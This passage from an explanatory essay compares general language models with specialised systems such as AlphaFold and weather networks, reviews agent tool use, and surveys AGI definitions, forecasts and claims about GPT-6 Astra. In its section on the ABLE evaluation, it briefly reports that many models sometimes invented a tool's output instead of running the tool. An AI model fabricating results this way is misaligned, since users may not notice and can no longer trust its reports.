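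AlphaEvolve is broader than AlphaTensor. DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve on problems that AlphaTensor's game could not represent, such as scheduling work in Google's data centres. But people had to write a test to score its programs for every problem, so it is general only across problems where somebody can write such a test.

### Medical exams

The best-known comparison in medicine dates from 2023. Google had tuned a language model on medical questions to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers then got 90.2% from GPT-4 without changing its weights. For each question, they found similar questions in a training set and added them to the prompt, along with GPT-4's own reasoning for each. They then asked the question several times, shuffling the options each time, and took the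 most common answer.

With simpler prompts, GPT-4 had scored lower than Med-PaLM 2, so the result depended as much on the prompting as on the general model. The prompt also included example medical questions with known answers, which gave GPT-4 some of the help that Med-PaLM 2 had got from tuning.

By 2025 a small specialised model could come close to a large general one at a much lower cost. Google reported that MedGemma, a medically tuned model with 27 billion parameters, scored 87.7% on MedQA, within three points of DeepSeek-R1, a general model about 25 times its size, at roughly a tenth of the running cost. OpenAI's general model o1-preview had already scored about 96% in 2024, so MedQA can barely distinguish the best models. The exam also gives the patient's history and test results in text, so a high score is weak evidence of which kind of system would do better with a raw scan.

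### Questions about proteins

AlphaFold specialises in proteins, but language models can answer other questions about them. *LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 12 sets of multiple-choice questions about proteins that became public only after the start of 2025, to prevent the models from remembering the answers. GPT-5 averaged 60.65%, while BioMedGPT-R1, the best of three language models tuned for biology, averaged 31.83%.

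A lead of nearly 29 points is impressive, but the biology models had only 8 to 17 billion parameters and more often failed to give a valid answer. GPT-5 also received pictures of each protein's structure along with its amino-acid sequence, while BioMedGPT-R1 received only the sequence. The pictures probably don't explain much of the gap, because they often didn't help. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 51.5% to 45.8% when Rong and colleagues added a picture.

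GPT-5's results also varied widely. It chose the right active site, the part of the protein where a reaction takes place, 84.9% of the time. It scored only 24% at choosing an enzyme's classification number and 17.1% at choosing the temperatures to which a protein is adapted. A protein's heat tolerance depends on subtle patterns along the whole chain. Evolla, one of the specialised models, scored 26.8% on the temperature task, but there were only 41 questions, so it got 11 right to GPT-5's seven.

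General models do not always beat specialised ones in biology. *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (2026) ranked 13 general and specialised language models on 26 tasks involving molecules and proteins, and no model dominated. Phi-4, a general model with only 14 billion parameters, came first on two of the harder tasks.

GPT-5 beat biology-tuned language models on LiveProteinBench, but this is not evidence that it could predict the coordinates of a protein's atoms, as AlphaFold does. None of the 12 tasks requires that prediction, and AlphaFold supplied the structures for the benchmark's pictures.

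### Reading DNA

*GenomeQA* (Long, Hou et al., 2026) tested six general language models on what raw DNA sequences contain. Half of the 5,200 questions had two options and half had four, so guessing would score 50% and 25% respectively. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall, with 66.27% on the two-option questions and 60.87% on the four-option ones. The table gives the highest score any of the six models reached on each task.

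| Task | Two options (chance 50%) | Four options (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Match a short DNA pattern to the protein that binds it | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Tell whether DNA comes from a virus, a bacterium or similar cell, or a more complex organism | 78.8% | 77.0% |
| Tell apart two kinds of switch that control genes | 70.6% | 66.0% |
| Find a protein's binding site in a longer sequence | 59.8% | 59.0% |
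| Predict chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA | 57.2% | 37.8% |
| Find splice sites, where cells cut and rejoin genetic messages | 54.4% | 33.4% |

The models did well with short patterns that biologists have named and described in print, but did only slightly better than chance at finding splice sites. They also struggled to apply biological knowledge to the sequences they were given. When Long and colleagues asked whether a sequence contained a binding site for CTCF, a protein that helps fold DNA into loops, GPT-5.1 scored 63.86% on the four-option questions. When they asked about the loops without naming CTCF, it scored 27.11% on the same sequences.

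An analysis of 200 of Gemini 3 Pro's errors found that 47% came from relying too much on familiar patterns and 32% from relying on the overall proportions of the four DNA letters. In 13%, the model failed to track the letters correctly, sometimes citing a stretch of DNA that was not in the sequence.

Specialised DNA models do well on tasks like these after training on labelled examples, but GenomeQA's main comparison includes only general models, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two. The specialists' scores also need some care, because *GENEB* (2026), which brings together 100 DNA classification tasks, warns that claims of a best result often depend on benchmark design. GenomeQA's results do show that general models are poor at some basic DNA-reading tasks, however well they answer written questions about genetics.

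### Weather forecasts

Specialised models have their clearest lead in weather forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from August 2026, concludes that no system built on a language model matches them at predicting numerical values such as temperature and wind speed. It gives no figure for the gap.

Specialised models set a high standard in weather forecasting. For decades the best forecasts came from programs that solve the equations of the atmosphere. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) finds that two neural networks, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, outperform the leading program of this type on a standard set of tests. The networks often start from a reconstruction of the weather that is not available in real time, so a fair test gives each model the same starting data. According to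 *ClimateLLM* (2025), GraphCast beat traditional forecasts on 90% of the quantities tested, and it can produce a ten-day global forecast in under a minute.

The AI weather model Pangu-Weather was trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2017, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026). At one global snapshot an hour, those 39 years contain about 342,000 snapshots. Pangu-Weather chains together separate networks that predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. A 31-hour forecast can use the 24-hour, 6-hour and 1-hour networks once each, so errors can build up over only three steps instead of the 31 that the 1-hour network alone would need.

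Having read about cold fronts does little to help a language model calculate tomorrow's wind speed at every point on a global grid. Language models are more useful for the decisions that follow a forecast, such as interpreting a warning or choosing which authority should act. According to the August survey, researchers shouldn't count better decisions as better meteorology. Written information can improve some forecasts, though. EventCast, which predicts online sales, uses a language model's summaries of promotions and holidays, which past sales figures alone would not reveal.

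### What decides who wins?

In these results, general models tend to win where the relevant knowledge has been written down and the answer can be checked by reasoning, and specialised models where the useful information is in large sets of measurements. The same pattern appears within GenomeQA, where the best model matched published DNA patterns well but could hardly find splice sites.

Checkable answers help general models because developers can use them for training, but they help specialised models too. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* points out that researchers could test AlphaFold's predictions against known structures. Weather records likewise contain the right answer to every past forecast. Where the information comes from seems to matter more than whether answers can be checked. A proof follows from axioms that a model already has,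 so the model can find the proof by reasoning. Tomorrow's weather depends on today's, and on regularities that people have recorded mostly as numbers.

A specialised system does not always need a large set of measurements. Héloïse Stevance, a physicist at Oxford, trained a system to detect supernovae using 15,000 examples and a laptop. A general model might learn to do this too, but few astronomers would need one for this task.

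Chess is a counterexample to the first half of the pattern. Its rules are short, many books explain how to play it, and anyone can check who won, yet the strongest players are specialised programs such as Stockfish. These programs examine huge numbers of positions very quickly, while a general model that writes out its reasoning in words searches slowly. Aristotle's gold medal is a milder exception, because a specialised system kept up with general models in a subject where the general models should have had the advantage.

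Neither general nor specialised models have a clear win in drug discovery, where the answer is not in text or existing measurements. AI is getting better at designing molecules that bind to a chosen protein, but most drugs that fail in trials do bind to their targets. They fail because the target was the wrong one, which takes years of tests in patients to discover. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded to design drugs with successors to AlphaFold, had not begun human trials by late 2026.

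The specialists' lead may also reflect what developers have chosen to put in the training data. If the mixed training that worked for Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues' small models also works at a larger scale, a general model trained on the full weather record might catch up with Pangu-Weather. Even then, people might not want to run a very large model for a forecast that a small one can produce in under a minute.

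### Why a win does not settle which is closer to AGI

AGI means matching human ability, and specialised systems often outperform people. No meteorologist could calculate a global forecast in their head, so a chatbot that loses to GraphCast has failed at something no person can do either. The loss would count against a claim to superhuman ability in every field, a much higher standard.

A general model's win in one field doesn't settle which kind of system is closer to AGI either, because it only shows depth in that field. Aristotle, which does only mathematics, and OpenAI's model, which can also draft a contract, both reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Their shared result doesn't show that OpenAI's model is broader, which we already knew from other evidence.

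Wins by different models also don't show that any single model is general. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. An internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra, the model that some executives were calling AGI, only helped to formalise and verify it. The same article lists very uneven results for Astra, including 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but Astra's excellence in mathematics did not bring equal success everywhere.

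It would matter much more if getting better at one science made a model better at other things. There is some evidence that it can. Researchers led by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a version of Alibaba's language model Qwen on questions and answers about protein folding, and its spatial, scientific and general reasoning improved. The work is preliminary, and other fine-tuning has made models worse at other tasks. If the result holds up, practice in a specialist's field could bring a general model closer to AGI even if the model never beats the specialist.

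## Does a language model that uses specialised models count as one general system?

A general language model doesn't have to outperform AlphaFold if it can call AlphaFold as a tool. Developers now connect language models to protein and genome models, databases and ordinary programs. The combined system can discuss a protein with a biologist and also supply its atomic coordinates. Whether this brings the language model closer to AGI depends on whether AlphaFold's skill counts as the language model's own.

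### How an agent runs a specialised model

A language model produces text, so other software has to run any tools it uses. The developer describes the available tools and their required inputs in the prompt. When the model writes a request in the specified format, the software runs the tool and adds the output to the prompt. The model then writes another request or answers the user. Developers usually call a language model that works in a loop like this an agent.

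The requests have to be exact. In an example from *BioTool* (2026), a user asked which genetic variants tend to occur together in one stretch of the goat genome. Claude 4.5 Sonnet entered the species as "goat", but the database needed the scientific name, *Capra hircus*. A far smaller model got it right after training on examples of such requests. This single case was picked to illustrate the value of that training, so it doesn't show how often Claude makes such mistakes.

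*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes a longer task, redesigning nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to bind to newer variants of the coronavirus.

1. One agent, in the role of principal investigator, set the agenda. Others acted as immunologists, biologists and machine-learning experts, and a critic checked for errors.
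2. The agents put together a series of existing programs to improve four known nanobodies.
3. ESM, a model that learned from protein sequences, evaluated possible mutations.
4. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold for proteins that fit together, predicted the structures of the mutated nanobodies.
5. Rosetta, a program for modelling molecules, refined those structures.
6. A weighted score combined the results and ranked the candidates, which produced 92 designs for laboratory tests.

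One redesigned nanobody could now bind to two newer variants, JN.1 and KP.3, and another could now bind to JN.1. A language model alone would have struggled to calculate the structures, and AlphaFold-Multimer has no input for a goal such as "bind to the new variant". But the laboratory results don't show how much the agents added, because a team of biologists might have done as well with the same three programs. To measure the gain, researchers would have to test the agents without the programs, and test people using the programs without the agents.

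*Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026) includes a rough version of half that comparison. ARGUS is an agent system that interprets single-letter changes in DNA. Its developers asked three language models about one such change, near the cancer gene MYC. The answers were confident but mixed well-known facts about the region with unverified claims about that exact position, and none mentioned any uncertainty. The developers call this an informal observation, not a controlled test.

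A specialised model wasn't enough by itself either. The AlphaGenome Atlas, a collection of Google DeepMind's genome predictions, gives the same change an impact score of 0.570, which indicates a strong effect on gene regulation. But ARGUS had to identify which proteins bind differently because of the change. The score is the same for every protein, so the developers didn't use it in the system's decisions.

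An agent must be able to operate a tool as well as choose it. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested language models on protein-design software. The two best models got perfect scores for finding information and choosing tools. In most runs they also redesigned a protein sequence with a program called ProteinMPNN, and they could interpret output from AlphaFold 3. Most of the other models could identify the right tool but often failed to run it. Many sometimes made up the tool's output instead, which is worse than an error message because the user may not notice.

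If a language model chooses the right program 95% of the time, runs it correctly 80% of the time and interprets the result correctly 90% of the time, and these failures are independent, it completes the task only about 68% of the time, even if the program never makes a mistake. A language model that uses AlphaFold can therefore be much less accurate at predicting protein structures than AlphaFold alone.

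### Google's study of scientists

In most research, a scientist still does the combining. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, looked at how scientists use the two kinds of AI. They had three sources of data:

- about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models;
- an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, with records of how often researchers cite them;
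- a survey of more than 600 scientists.

Codreanu and colleagues matched all three to the same list of scientific tasks to compare what each kind of AI is used for. Scientists mostly used language models for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. They used specialised models to predict, classify, simulate and generate data in their own fields. The tasks overlapped little, and the researchers conclude that the two kinds of AI complement each other.

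In economics, two goods are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Little overlap in their uses is compatible with that but doesn't prove it. People use shovels and violins for different things, but owning a shovel doesn't make a violin more useful. It would be stronger evidence if scientists got more out of specialised models after gaining access to a language model. This is plausible, since a chatbot can write the code that runs a protein model.

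The evidence is also smaller than the figure of 15 million suggests. Mail.ru's *Google выяснил, сколько своих рабочих задач люди доверяют ИИ* reports that the sample covers two weeks in April 2026 and that 86% of the conversations were unrelated to work. That leaves roughly two million conversations across all occupations. Codreanu and colleagues then removed educational use, kept the occupations where research is concentrated, and used a classifier to identify the scientific work. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة لـ«غوغل»: الذكاء الاصطناعي يساعد الموظفين أكثر مما يستبدلهم*, the sample also leaves out Gemini Enterprise and Google Workspace, the versions that organisations use.

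The survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain may over-represent frequent users of AI because it drew on online panels, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Records of use also don't show whether the AI succeeded. Google's researchers say this about their own Gemini sample, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Study Says AI Is Helping Workers, Not Replacing Them*.

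Fifteen of the study's 18 authors list Google or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Google sells access to Gemini and owns the company that made AlphaFold, so it benefits if scientists need both. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found a similar pattern of use for language models. It analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. All three authors work for OpenAI, but OpenAI and Google have no reason to support each other's products.

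The division of labour suggests that in 2026 language models had not taken over the work of specialised models. Even together, the two kinds of model don't cover all of science. In the Google survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, although Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study didn't examine how good those hypotheses were. James Zou of Stanford University, who has built systems that combine language models with AlphaFold, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

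### Many services, many agents or one model

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that a large collection of AI services, each with a limited job such as translating a document or designing a circuit, could provide general capability without a general agent. In Drexler's view, the collection is general even if it lacks a service for some task, because it can develop one. Developing new services is itself a service that AI can increasingly automate.

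On this view, AlphaFold and a chatbot could both be parts of the same general system. The chatbot would contribute more, because it can interpret requests, connect other services and help to write new ones, while AlphaFold adds only one ability. AlphaFold also shows how much human work adding one ability can take. If people have to do that much for each new task, the generality belongs to them as much as to the software.

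In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have different skills and coordinate with one another, though none is general by itself. For example, one agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures, a third run the calculations and a fourth write the report. If AGI arrives this way, developers who test one model at a time could miss it.

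The patchwork idea gives specialised models a bigger part in AGI than most of the scales do, because a group gains more from a member with a rare skill than from a copy of an existing member. But a group can fail in ways its members don't. If the agent that extracts the figures misreads one, the others may build on the mistake.

A third group wants to combine specialised and general ability in a single system. In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) propose "specialised generalists", systems that outperform 90% of human experts in at least one field and are no worse than an unskilled person at almost everything else. They add a "broad" column between narrow and general in the Levels of AGI table, and divide the route to AGI into stages.

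| Stage | Expert skill | General skill |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 90th percentile of skilled adults in one field | An unskilled person or slightly better |
| Competent | About 20% of typical tasks | At least the median skilled adult |
| Expert | 90th percentile on about 90% of tasks | Between the 50th and 90th percentiles |
| Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile across a wide range of tasks | The same |

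AlphaFold has the expert skill for the first stage but not the general skill, and an ordinary chatbot has only the general skill. Zhang and colleagues think it's quicker to start with the chatbot and deepen some of its skills than to wait for all of them to improve together, partly because success in a valuable field should produce useful data for further training.

The 20% in the second stage comes from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects. Zhang and colleagues infer that a system with 20% of the skills could handle nearly 80% of typical situations. This is only an assumption about work, though it might be true of a phrasebook, and a system that can do 80% of a surgeon's job can't replace the surgeon.

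Researchers have since tried to build such models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Zhou works, released Intern-S1 in 2025 and described it as a specialised generalist. Its developers trained it further on 5 trillion tokens, about half of them from scientific fields. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the language model Qwen to produce the structures of single protein chains, a task AlphaFold was built for.

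Calpha can output text or protein structures, but its scores were lower on long chains. The protein training also lowered its accuracy on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 77.4% to 70.3%. Mixing some of the original training data back in might reduce this loss, as it did for InstructGPT. For now, a language model can get protein structures by calling a separate program, without losing any general skill.

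### Does the caller get the credit?

It seems natural to credit an agent that uses specialised models only for what it does itself, as we do with people. A biologist who looks up a predicted protein structure gets credit for knowing which protein to look up, whether to trust the prediction and what to do next, but not for making the prediction. There is also a good case for crediting the agent and its tools together.

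One argument for counting a composite as one system is that users care about results. If it reliably answers questions about protein structures, it makes no difference to a drug company which part did the calculation. Morris and colleagues' first principle, which ignores how a system does a task, supports the same view. Human brains also have separate regions for vision and movement, and we don't consider people less intelligent because of this.

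It is also hard to say where one model ends. Calpha outputs structures through SimpleFold, a module that had already learned to predict them before it became part of Calpha. SimpleFold gets all its information about the protein from the language model's internal activity. If it ran as a separate program and received the amino-acid sequence as text, most people would call it a tool. The internal connection could still matter, because Liu and colleagues hope that Calpha's reasoning in language will one day influence the structures it predicts, though they haven't tested this yet.

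Crediting the whole system with the skills of everything it uses has no obvious limit. A chatbot that can send email could forward a hard question to a structural biologist and pass on the reply. By the same logic, both the chatbot and the email program would then have the biologist's skill. Some of the tools that agents use are also closer to reference books than to skills. *Gemini for Science* describes Google's Science Skills, which connect agents to the AlphaFold Database, a store of existing predictions. Retrieving a prediction is useful, and Google claims that such tools cut hours of work to minutes, but it is much easier than making the prediction.

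Splitting the credit between the parts doesn't solve this, because a part's fair share of the credit is a poor measure of how intelligent it is. Suppose a language model alone scores 0 on a task, AlphaFold alone also scores 0 because nobody has given it a sequence, and together they score 1. Adding either one to the other raises the score by 1, so their contributions add up to 2, although the total score is only 1. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, deals with such cases by averaging a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could join. It gives each of them half the credit. But if a ten-line script that passes sequences to AlphaFold replaces the language model, the script gets half as well.

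It is more useful to compare the language model with a person who has the same tools. A biologist and an agent that both have AlphaFold will get the same structure for the same sequence, so any difference between them comes from how well they choose, run and interpret the tools, which are tasks AlphaFold can't do. The comparison is also realistic, because professionals work with tools.

Counting a language model and AlphaFold as one system makes little difference to a score for generality. None of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities involves predicting protein structures, so giving GPT-5 access to AlphaFold would leave its score at 57%. On a list of a thousand tasks, AlphaFold might add one or two that GPT-5 couldn't already do. Under Chollet's measure, AlphaFold would count as built-in knowledge, which helps with proteins but not with learning an unrelated skill.

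Tools with many uses matter much more. A program that gave GPT-5 a dependable long-term memory could add as many as ten points to its score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale if evaluators counted the program as part of the system. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also varied greatly with the software that managed its memory. Evaluators therefore need to say which tools they counted as part of the system, especially those that provide memory or run code.

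Judging the whole system is better for deciding whether AGI has arrived, because the system's effects would be the same whether it was one network or fifty. It is less helpful for comparing a language model with AlphaFold, which can be done by removing each from the system in turn. The system can still do nearly everything without AlphaFold, but without the language model it can only predict structures for people who already know how to use AlphaFold.

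### The breakup of the AlphaFold team

In late July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* summarises the report. Over the previous year, DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work, including projects based on Gemini. Nearly a quarter of the full-time authors had left the company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, had moved to a Google team working to improve the company's AI for coding, then announced he was leaving for Anthropic.

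DeepMind, which made the best-known specialised model, has changed its strategy for scientific AI, though this does not necessarily mean it has given up on specialised models. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its work on AI for science, said that for nine years the strategy had been to give each project one concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved". The Decoder reports that DeepMind is now also building Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. DeepMind attributed the moves to changing scientific priorities, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026).

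A simpler explanation for at least some of the moves is that the team had finished. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won in 2020, told Randolph for *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could clearly succeed or fail, and had succeeded. Hard problems remain, such as predicting how proteins change shape as they work, but DeepMind hadn't set out to solve those. A DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph that many of the moves were more than a year old, so they were not a sudden reaction to the latest language models.

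Many of the researchers moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic Labs rather than to language models. DeepMind released its AlphaGenome Atlas in September, after the news of the breakup. Google is also adding another company's specialised scientific models to its cloud marketplace to complement Gemini, according to The Next Web's *Google Cloud will sell specialist AI models built for science*. Anthropic, Jumper's new employer, combines the two kinds of model as well. Mackenzie reports in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that Anthropic's research assistant comes with more than 60 connectors for work in fields such as genomics and structural biology.

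Staffing is also weak evidence about the route to AGI because companies assign people to the work they expect to pay off. Google was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI to sell coding agents, which would be a good reason to move talented engineers even if language models led nowhere near AGI. Rival companies watch each other, so several of them making the same choice is weaker evidence than it looks. A general model that learned to predict protein structures as well as AlphaFold, without calling a specialised model, would be much stronger evidence. Calpha is a step in that direction, but it still depends on a module that had already learned to fold proteins.

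## How does the choice of criterion change forecasts of AGI?

Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but they also use "AGI" for different events. "Different people are talking about different things," thezvi wrote in the November 2026 blog post *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where members post forecasts and revise them as news comes in. It has two long-running questions about general AI, each with criteria set in advance for what would count as achieving it.

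To count as "weakly general", a single software system has to do four things that a typical person with a college education finds easy. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* lists them:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to;
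- reach the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The question's original title called such a system the first "Artificial General Intelligence". Metaculus now calls it "weakly general" and has a harder question about "the first general AI system". The harder tasks only have to be possible for some people. They include these, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*:

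- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine;
- control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions;
- average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields.

There is also a programming test.

In July 2026 the median forecasts were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2032 for the first general AI system. By late October the medians on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. Each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, so the gap of about three years probably comes mostly from the criteria. The model car requirement in the general AI question may explain much of it, since none of the weaker criteria requires a robot.

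The October range for weakly general AI began on 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast. The range can start in the past because the system's date counts from when developers first describe it publicly, even if people only later agree that it qualifies. Some forecasters apparently think a qualifying system already exists. But the limit on SAT exams in the training data could disqualify a model trained on dozens of them from the web, however good it is at mathematics.

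A third Metaculus question covers the time from weakly general AI to the first superintelligent AI, and its median is 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. This order may result from combining medians from different groups of forecasters, as only 357 people answered the third question. Superintelligence could also come first because a system could be far better than people at thinking and still be unable to build a model car.

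### Could a specialised scientific model settle either question?

AlphaFold 2, a weather model or a genome model would fail all of these criteria. The harder forecasting question includes exam questions on science, but a system has to read them to answer them.

A collection of specialised models would also have trouble qualifying. Metaculus requires a "unified" system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during a game, and its criteria exclude a set of sub-systems that each handle one of the tasks. Drexler's collection of AI services might therefore fail to count, even if it could do everything on the list. A language model that calls AlphaFold could still qualify, but AlphaFold would not help it meet the criteria.

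In practice, these forecasts are about general models. Someone who thinks AGI will develop from a scientific model could still answer the questions, but would have to estimate when that model's successors will be able to hold a conversation and play Atari games.

### Stricter definitions and earlier dates

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 using a much more demanding definition, which requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

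The 2050 forecast assumes that AGI will exist by 2100, which makes AGI sound closer than the panel's answers imply. The panel's median probability that AGI will exist by 2100 was 80%. Someone who held both median views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and would consider it more likely than not only by some later date.

Demis Hassabis also defines AGI demandingly, as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Yet in October 2026 he told an interviewer that he expected it within two to three years, Mint reports. In December 2025 his estimate had been five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, so the late end of his range moved from about 2035 to 2029 in ten months. In April he had listed what was still missing, including continuous learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning. He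 has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously, which is a reason to treat his dates with some care.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has raised his estimate of the probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids the term AGI in its main forecasts and defines two narrower milestones instead. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is roughly reached when an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The contributors' probabilities for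 Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests that are easy for a college-educated person | Median September 2027 |
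| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognition | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus | One system passes harder tests, including robotic assembly | Median November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

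Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, because stricter ones don't always have later dates. The AI Futures group thinks it quite possible that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would presumably also meet the Forecasting Research Institute's less strict definition, which the median expert expected AI to meet in 2050. The group and the median expert therefore also disagree about how fast AI will progress.

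Part of the gap comes from timing, because the institute's panel answered before GPT-6 Astra came out. Metaculus's median forecast for the first general AI system moved from September 2032 in March to November 2030 in October, under unchanged criteria. But that shift of about two years is small compared with the gap of more than twenty years.

### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

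Neither man defined AGI, but Huang had done so earlier in the year, when he said on a podcast that it already existed. By his definition, as R&D World describes it, an AI agent would only have to create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. A program that was good at making viral apps might do that without being able to do much else. Huang himself said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents would build a company like Nvidia.

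Both companies also benefit from the claim. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. He expects Astra still fails at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here.

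On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed and concluded that none is generally accepted. For some, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it could cite only earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain. Other proposals, such as Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar house, need a robot. Astra's available scores were middling to good, at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks on the command line. OpenAI reported these figures itself, and neither test has a pass mark for AGI.

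At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, made a bet about ten tasks. They would accept success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a film the system has never seen, writing a long program without bugs, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. AlphaFold comes closest to the last task, since Hassabis and Jumper won a Nobel Prize for it, but people chose the problem and designed the network. Even with full credit for that task, AlphaFold would have completed only one of the ten.

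*On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes a post Marcus wrote when Astra came out, which said that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks as far as he knew. The post predates Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which some judges might accept as a discovery of the required calibre, although a mathematician also worked on it. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. That seems right, since most people will never make a Nobel-calibre discovery. However, a system could fail two of the hardest tasks and still pass.

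| Criterion | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Probably yes | In 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time |
| Breadth and depth without perfection (Chen and colleagues) | Probably yes | They thought earlier models already did |
| Full range of human cognition (Hassabis) | No | In October he still put AGI two to three years away |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | No, as of September | Marcus knew of no AI that had done even one |
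| Either question on Metaculus | Not shown | Both were still open in late October |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | No data | ARC-AGI-3 covers only abstract games |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No data | The scores listed in August stopped at GPT-5 |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No data | No test covers most paid work |

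AlphaFold would fail on every row.

### Which kind of system brings AGI sooner?

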